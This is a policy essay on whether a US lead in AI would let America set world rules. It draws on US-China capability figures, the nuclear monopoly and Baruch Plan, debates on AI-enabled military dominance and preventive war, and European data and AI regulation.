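| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | about 38,500 |
| Cities with robotaxis, early 2026 | more than 20 | 6 |
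| Use of cloud computing | about 28% | about 60% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

China publishes more AI research than the United States, and its papers attract more citations in total. It is also catching up in the most influential work. In 2021, 64 of the 100 most cited papers had American authors and 33 had Chinese ones. But Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of all publications, so the exact shares are uncertain. Papers are also a poorer guide to the frontier than they used to be. Companies made over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, but they accounted for only six of the 100 most cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. And rivals can use published results too. Publication counts therefore mainly measure activity, though they also indicate how many capable researchers a country has. Americans have more reason to worry that the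 number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

**Patents.** Patent counts are the weakest guide in the table. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention in one country, but it is poor evidence that the invention is any good. After ten years, 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations from later patents, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are an imperfect measure too. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, so if Americans cite more earlier work than the Chinese do, that alone raises the share of American patents that get cited. American filings also cite Chinese patents often, far more than Chinese filings cite American ones.

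**Robots.** The robot figures are closer to a measure of power, because robots produce goods. China installed about nine times as many as the United States in 2025, and Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made 195,000 of them. But China also has far more factory workers. According to the German trade magazine Computer & Automation, it has 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, fewer than the United States, which ranks eighth in the world. Many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements, so the figures are a better measure of manufacturing than of AI. They will matter more for AI if China succeeds in its plan to direct AI research towards machines that act in the physical world.

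**Electricity.** China is adding far more electricity supply than the United States. It added 315 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025 and about 950 GW over five years, according to Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University in DigiChina's collection. The United States has recently added roughly 50 GW a year in large power plants of all kinds. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so average output is a fairer measure than capacity. If the panels China added in 2025 average 15% of their maximum output, they supply about 47 GW, which is more than the 29.6 GW power capacity of all the world's AI data centres that year, by Stanford HAI's figures.

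Electricity helps a country compete in AI only if it has enough chips to use it, and China has too few. America has the chips but is struggling to connect them to the grid. If China gets enough chips, it will be able to power them quickly. Its Five-Year Plan aims to expand the electricity supply, with targets of about 110 GW of nuclear power and at least 100 GW of offshore wind.

China can build quickly, and robotaxis are a good example. American companies began testing them years earlier, but the Chinese government lets companies experiment in limited areas while it works out rules for liability and insurance. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in DigiChina's collection that China can coordinate laws, permits and local trials faster once it decides that an industry is strategic. The same ability to build quickly also produced data centres China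 didn't need. But America is not slow at everything. It has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though a small server building and a giant AI campus each count as one.

### American advantages in money and use

Private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China in 2025. According to the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's report, this comparison leaves out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year. Adding this yearly average to China's private investment would still leave the United States with 14 times as much. State funding has probably grown since 2023, and none of these figures include what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own data centres. Investment figures also don't measure results, and some of the money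 will be wasted.

The United States ranks 24th in the world in public use of generative AI, at 28.3%, far behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. Stanford HAI finds that use generally rises with income, so US use is lower than the country's wealth would suggest. Among organisations surveyed worldwide, 88% used AI in 2025, and China and Europe had the largest increases over the year. But few used it extensively, and the share using AI agents was below 10% in almost every business function.

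The clearest American advantage in adopting AI is cloud computing, which lets a company rent computing power and software over the internet. A company already in the cloud can add an AI service without buying machines. Many Chinese state companies and government offices still run their own small data centres, where it is harder to use scarce AI chips efficiently. The United States may therefore be better prepared for the widespread use of AI that China has made its national goal.

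### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the main theoretical reason why these figures matter. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and lead to further inventions. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing treats AI as one.

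Ding argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely, even if others invented it. An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry while it is young and very profitable, but Ding argues that most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come decades after its invention, when ordinary companies in many industries have learned to use it. To spread the technology, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant scientists, along with common technical standards and close ties between universities and industry.

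One of Ding's cases is the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Germany led in chemistry and dominated the new synthetic dye industry, and Americans who wanted the best scientific training often went there. Germany should therefore have taken the lead if dominating new industries were what mattered. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that any part fits any product of the same model. The method spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and machine shops gradually adopted the standard screw thread that William Sellers had proposed in 1864.

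The screw thread also suggests that an economic lead does not always let a country set rules for others. Wide use at home made Sellers's thread an American standard, but Britain kept its own even after America had become the larger and more productive economy. The two countries agreed on a common thread only after the Second World War.

The theory doesn't clearly favour China in AI. Ding thought the United States was better placed because it had a broader base of AI engineers and stronger links between research and industry. In DigiChina's collection, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University also describes weak links between research and industry in China, where state universities and institutes make many of the discoveries and companies often fail to use them. AI+ can be read as an attempt to fix this. But announcing a policy doesn't guarantee diffusion, and the cloud figures suggest that China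 started well behind.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when diffusion beats invention. Suppose that

national gain = share of work that uses AI × productivity gain on that work.

Country A has the better models, which raise productivity by 12%, but uses them for only 30% of its work. Country B's models raise productivity by 10%, and it uses them for 60%. Overall, A gains 3.6% and B gains 6%, despite B's worse models. To match B without using AI more widely, A would need models that raise productivity by 20%, twice as much as B's. A lead of a few months would rarely make that much difference if AI improves gradually. It could if AI improves very fast, or if only the newest models can do some valuable kind of work.

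Ding's theory could fail for AI in another way. Unlike electricity, AI can write software and teach people how to use it. If it takes over much of the work of adapting businesses to AI, a large supply of engineers will matter less, and the best models might spread with little human help. History is also a limited guide, since there have been only a few industrial revolutions. And diffusion requires compute, so American export controls can slow the spread of AI in China as well as Chinese research.

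### Whether China is racing

The argument for staying ahead usually assumes that China is also racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the story dangerous because believing it could make it come true.

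Good evidence supports his view of the Chinese government. Its main AI programme concerns applications. An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors adds that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, not to a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues point out that the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race are also missing. Chinese companies publish the weights of models close to their best, which would make little sense for a country hoping to keep a decisive advantage to itself.

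This evidence has limits. A secret programme would not appear in published plans, although one large enough to compete with American companies would need too many chips to hide easily. China may also be holding back because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a strategy based on diffusion suits China's strengths, such as its industry and sector-specific data. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to choose that strategy whatever it thinks of superintelligence, and might choose differently if it had more.

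Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he wants to create AGI, and the heads of Zhipu AI and Alibaba have expressed similar aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the eventual goal. These companies have much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese companies also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, so they have less reason to put all their resources into larger language models.

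Xi Jinping's statements don't fully support either side. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI was strategically important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he called on the Politburo to mobilise the whole country's resources for AI, while stressing self-reliance and practical applications. Three months later he questioned whether every province needed to build up industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. These statements show that he wants China to compete in AI, but not that he expects a single breakthrough to decide the contest.

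China is competing for markets, industrial strength and independence from American suppliers. There is little public evidence that its government is racing for superintelligence, though some Chinese companies want to build it. That lack of evidence undermines the threshold version of the argument much more than the market-share version. If China is holding back and the United States races because it believes otherwise, the two countries may miss the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither races.

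Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race could also push China into one, and this may already have begun in a small way. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai said the opening of the American Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is one person's account, and it concerns safety rather than a new programme. Stronger evidence of a race would be Beijing taking control of Chinese companies' chips, stopping them from publishing their best models, or making AI research secret.

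## The US nuclear monopoly and a military lead from AI

Governments ran the race to build the atomic bomb in secret, and the United States won it. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. No other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. This lead of just over four years was longer than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks would be decisive in AI. If being first with a powerful technology lets a country write the rules, there should be some evidence of it from those years.

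### A small stockpile

The US government later declassified the size of its stockpile. The Soviet numbers are historians' estimates.

| Year | US nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

The air force could not have used even these weapons quickly. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, in 1948 it took 39 men more than two days to assemble one bomb, and only about 30 bombers could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The officers expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and they doubted that the bombing would keep its army out of Western Europe.

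### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed worldwide rules for atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as delegate, presented them to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all uranium mines and all plants that could make material for bombs. It would license harmless uses and send inspectors to every country. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, America would stop making atomic bombs and give up the ones it had.

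Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while America still had bombs. Gromyko's required America to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. On 1 July, during the talks, the American armed forces exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

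The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement to take effect but never got it, and Stalin continued building his bomb.

Like the American plan of 1946, Aschenbrenner's proposal for AI has the leader offer its rival safety and a share of the benefits in return for accepting controls. But he would wait until China could see that it had lost, and Stalin had no reason to think the Soviet Union had. Accepting the American plan would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, while refusing it meant a few dangerous years followed by equality.

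### What the monopoly did and did not buy

The bomb did not make Stalin give up Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but these planes had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs. He broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

The small stockpile was one reason the monopoly achieved so little. The other was that a threat to destroy Soviet cities was hard to believe unless the stakes were enormous, so even a weapon that powerful was of little use for enforcing ordinary rules. Few people would have expected Truman to kill millions of people in a recently allied country because Stalin had rejected a plan for inspecting uranium mines.

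The monopoly did have value. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947 and could still promise to defend Western Europe, as it formally did in the NATO treaty of April 1949. Fear of the bomb may also explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, though historians cannot say what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the bomb.

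America wrote many of the rules of the post-war economy, but most of this influence came from sources other than its nuclear monopoly. The Bretton Woods conference, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, took place in July 1944, a year before the first nuclear test. The countries there needed American money and goods. This favours the market-share version of the argument over the threshold version, because economic strength brought agreements that military technology did not.

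The monopoly also led Britain, an ally, to build its own bomb. British scientists had worked on the American project, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets. That October the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, demanded a British bomb with a Union Jack on it, and Britain tested one in 1952. European calls for independent AI models after the withdrawal of Fable 5 come from the same worry about relying on America.

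### Treaties after the monopoly

The important nuclear treaties came after both superpowers had the bomb. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two superpowers could detect such tests from outside each other's territory, so they did not need the inspections they had disagreed about in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament.

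America still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1963, about 28,000 to 4,000. But 4,000 were enough to destroy America, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both governments wanted to reduce the danger and keep other countries from getting the bomb. The countries ahead wrote rules for those behind, as step 3 predicts, but they had to write them together. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs.

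Supporters of the threshold version can accept this history and still argue that a few dozen bombs were not a decisive strategic advantage but superintelligence would be. The nuclear case is stronger evidence against the weaker claim that a large military lead lets its holder set the rules even when it falls short of that threshold.

### How spies shortened the lead

In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had passed its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Historians often estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

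Espionage could shorten an AI lead by more than it shortened the nuclear monopoly. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. A thief who copies a model's parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. However, a shortage of chips would limit what China could do with a stolen model.

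### From better models to military dominance

If AI does speed up its own improvement, as in the threshold version of the argument, a short lead in models could become a very large one. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would still have to disable the systems the rival uses to order a nuclear strike, destroy the rival's weapons before launch, or shoot down its missiles in flight.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make any of these reliable. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts with things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. A superintelligence would also depend on slow organisations. If it invented a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, people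 would still have to build factories, agree on thousands of details and train an army to use them.

A nuclear power can protect its command systems from cyberattack by cutting them off from outside networks, and most already do so to some degree. Where it has to use radio, it can add codes from random tables printed on paper. Fearon adds that an attack on communications would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the connection came back.

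**Submarines and mobile missiles.** AI could combine data from many sensors to find weapons that are now hard to track. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives the example of detecting a submarine from tiny changes in water temperature or from its wake. But the attacker has to find and destroy almost everything at the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is

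0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Even if the attacker had a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. Fearon's deeper objection is that the attacker would not know whether the true figure was 99% or 80%, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

The Modern War Institute essay predicts that AI will help those who hide as well as those who search. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine's noise, and fake images could fool satellites. A country a few months behind in AI would still have good tools for this.

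A missile defence would have to stop nearly every warhead, including those on missiles that change course unpredictably, and distinguish warheads from cheap decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. Fearon also suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, and points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking airfields there.

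If he is right, a country far ahead in AI would face a problem that America already has with North Korea. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Despite its enormous advantage, America has also failed to get North Korea to stop its nuclear programme.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that AI able to control people's minds would defeat his argument, though he thinks such AI is fanciful. His confidence also depends on the rival having time to respond. New submarines take years to build, so a government that learned late that its existing ones could be detected could be vulnerable for a while.

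Still, his objections put the burden of proof on those who expect an AI lead to defeat a nuclear power. They are much less reassuring for the roughly 180 countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces more effective, and says an army that could shut down its enemy's communications while protecting its own could gain a great deal, at least in the short run. An AI lead might therefore increase America's power over smaller countries without giving it power over China, the rival that the argument is mainly about.

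### The evidence from 2026

Hacking provides the best evidence so far that an AI lead can have military value. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who knows of such a flaw before the software's maker does may be able to use it to break in. Anthropic sold the model only to selected organisations that would use it for defence, and committed $100 million in free use. For some weeks, Anthropic probably had the world's best tool for finding these flaws.

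The lead did not stay exclusive for long. In June, Anthropic itself put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards. On 1 September, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Chinese open-weight models were probably six or seven months behind in hacking.

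A lead in finding software flaws is also hard to keep as a weapon, because Americans and Chinese use much of the same software. If the leading country reports a flaw, the maker repairs it for everybody, but if it keeps the flaw secret to use against a rival, its own hospitals and banks stay exposed until someone else finds and reports it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its lead mainly to repair software.

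The same choice came up in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

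By December the findings were more serious and the companies more secretive. On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, called for faster upgrades to encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies supported the call. On Saturday Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

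Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its technology chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA.

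In this case, the lead gave the US power over other countries' security. The US government knew about a danger to everyone, decided which allies to tell, and influenced when the public found out. Other governments had to prepare without knowing exactly what was wrong. In principle, the US could also have told nobody and tried to read other countries' messages.

Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in cryptography, so neither had an exclusive lead even within America. In their statement, they pointed out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appeared to confirm that they were continuing, and argued that a halt would not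 stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

How long such a discovery stays useful also depends on how quickly others change their systems. The new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. According to the British agency, they already protect about 70% of the country's internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030. A country that switches slowly could remain exposed for years after its rivals have caught up in AI.

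American forces also used AI in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, a Palantir system that helps officers find and choose targets, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

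Maven is evidence that AI can speed up an attack on a country without nuclear weapons, much as Fearon expects. It is weak evidence about a war with China, which could hit back at American bases and cities. The campaign also didn't depend on a long lead in models. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, and rivals match any given Claude model within months. America's advantage came from combining a model with aircraft, missiles, satellites and trained officers, which are harder for other countries to acquire than a model.

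### Attacking before the lead becomes decisive

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. The rival could promise not to abuse its future power, but nobody could enforce the promise later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think preventive war is most plausible when countries cannot make such promises believable.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates the temptation. A government rates both a nuclear war and domination by its rival as losses of 100. It thinks that the rival has a 50% chance of achieving dominance if left alone. It considers two kinds of attack:

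| | Chance of stopping the rival | Expected gain | Chance of nuclear war | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes on data centres | 50% | 25 | 30% | 30 |
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 10 | 2% | 2 |

The expected gain from an attack is the loss of 100 that it could prevent, times the 50% chance that the rival would succeed, times the chance that the attack stops it. Sabotage is worth the risk, but air strikes are not. If the government becomes 90% sure that the rival will succeed, the expected gain from air strikes rises to 45 and exceeds their cost, even if the rival's AI has not changed.

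Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, also focuses on beliefs in his chapter in the same collection as Fearon's. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, leaders who feared that it could might attack. Mueller describes three ways for a country to discourage such an attack. It can protect and hide its AI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by being open about its work or sharing technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

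Leaders may have little reliable information about how close a rival is to catching up. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe the monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute essay points out that no filter will detect a superintelligence, and that even its developers may recognise it only gradually.

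Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty is the main danger, so faster and more open development could make the world safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that haste leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on both speed and openness, but a government that thinks the winner will dominate the loser has a strong reason to keep its progress secret.

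The nuclear precedent is somewhat reassuring. A few prominent Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces, but Truman rejected the idea. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's officials sounded out Moscow about action against China's nuclear programme. Moscow was not interested, and China tested its bomb the following year. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could respond with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine America or China attacking the other over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips and is already the subject of a dispute that could lead to war.

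### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose turning this danger into a source of stability. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the national commission on AI, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their account, no country would make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks on power plants or data centres, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked.

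The proposal contradicts step 2 of the argument for dominance, because a leader would lose its lead just before it became decisive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who criticised the proposal, argues that the threat is not credible because neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Cold War deterrence was simpler because a country had to respond only to a nuclear attack, which it could hardly miss, whereas under MAIM it has to decide that another country's research has gone too far.

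Sabotage short of bombing is more plausible. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to America and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A delay of months could matter in a close AI race, though it would also give the victim a reason to hide its next project.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that America prepare for whatever path AI takes by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep options open, and it does not require America to win the AI race or slow it down. It would also reduce the temptation to strike first, because a country that expects to withstand its rival's AI has less to fear from falling behind.

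### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, America's rivals must see an American lead as a threat to their existence, and may attack to stop it. Racing also leaves less time to make sure people can control the technology. And a government strong enough to dominate every other country could probably dominate its own citizens too. This last risk undermines step 4, because the case for American rules relies on democratic checks on the US government.

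Katzke and Futerman argue that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each country prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. This is their reply to supporters of racing who might say that losing would still be worse than winning under these conditions.

Suppose a country gets 3 points if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 3p points on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better when 3p > p + 1, which is true when p is above one half, meaning the other country is more likely than not to hold back.

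The conclusion holds only if the danger is large enough to make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. Someone who expects a quick and safe American victory would value racing alone above 3 again, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma. But they would have to explain why a rival facing permanent defeat would do nothing to prevent it.

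## Rules made by those who were not ahead

The European Union wrote rules for personal data that American companies obeyed, even though those companies dominated the internet at the time. If step 3 of the argument is right, countries without the best technology should rarely be able to write rules that the leader obeys.

### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people in the EU new rights to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and it requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, to collect that data. Europe had no companies to match Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, which were all American. But the GDPR covers any company in the world that offers goods or services to people in the EU or tracks what they do there. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover,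 whichever is higher.

The EU's power came from its market, which then had more than 500 million people, most of them well off by world standards. A company could escape the law by leaving, and a few did, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, which blocked European readers. Facebook stayed in Europe, where it earned about a quarter of its revenue.

A company that obeys European rules in Europe doesn't have to follow them elsewhere, and whether it does depends largely on cost. In an example with invented figures, two American companies can each run one system for everybody or pay an extra $20 million a year to run a separate one for Europe. The first sells software and would lose $5 million a year by giving all its customers European rights, so it runs one system. The second sells advertising based on personal data and would lose $100 million a year, so it runs two.

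Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to consumers worldwide. Facebook, however, prepared in the spring of 2018 to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America out of the law's reach. Until then, everyone outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, and the change would move these users to its American company. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who in 2012 named the spread of European rules the "Brussels effect", argues that it depends on companies finding it too hard or too expensive to treat Europe separately.

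The GDPR also spread through foreign governments. Companies can send Europeans' data to another country without extra safeguards only if the EU judges that country's privacy protection adequate. Japan added special protections for European data and won that judgement in 2019. Brazil passed a law closely modelled on the GDPR. The United States was far ahead of Europe in internet technology, but it also changed its surveillance rules so that its companies could keep doing business there. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for sending data to America because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. President Biden then put new limits on the agencies and set up a body to hear Europeans' complaints.

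Writing the rules did not help Europe catch up, and Europe still has no rival to Google or Facebook. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store and linked the GDPR to the disappearance of about a third of the available apps.

### The AI Act's slow start

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the same reach, since it applies to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or that doctors use in medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current timetable:

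| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summaries for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
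| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the postponement was "not about backing down". Companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply, and these were late. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* adds that large American and European companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had also objected. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed to the postponement, because the standards really were late. But the EU faced no such threat over chips when it introduced the GDPR.

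The delay may permanently exempt some systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply eventually. In Soares (2026), *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives hiring software as an example. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warns in the same article that companies now have a reason to rush their riskiest products to market.

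Other critics think the EU changed too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The EU also tightened some rules. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, negotiators added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and restored a duty to register systems that developers consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

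The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter most to the leading American companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand evaluations of a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) notes. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. OpenAI then asked California to treat developers who had signed the European code as complying with the state's requirements. It was asking the state to accept European rules, much as companies had once built their privacy systems around the GDPR.

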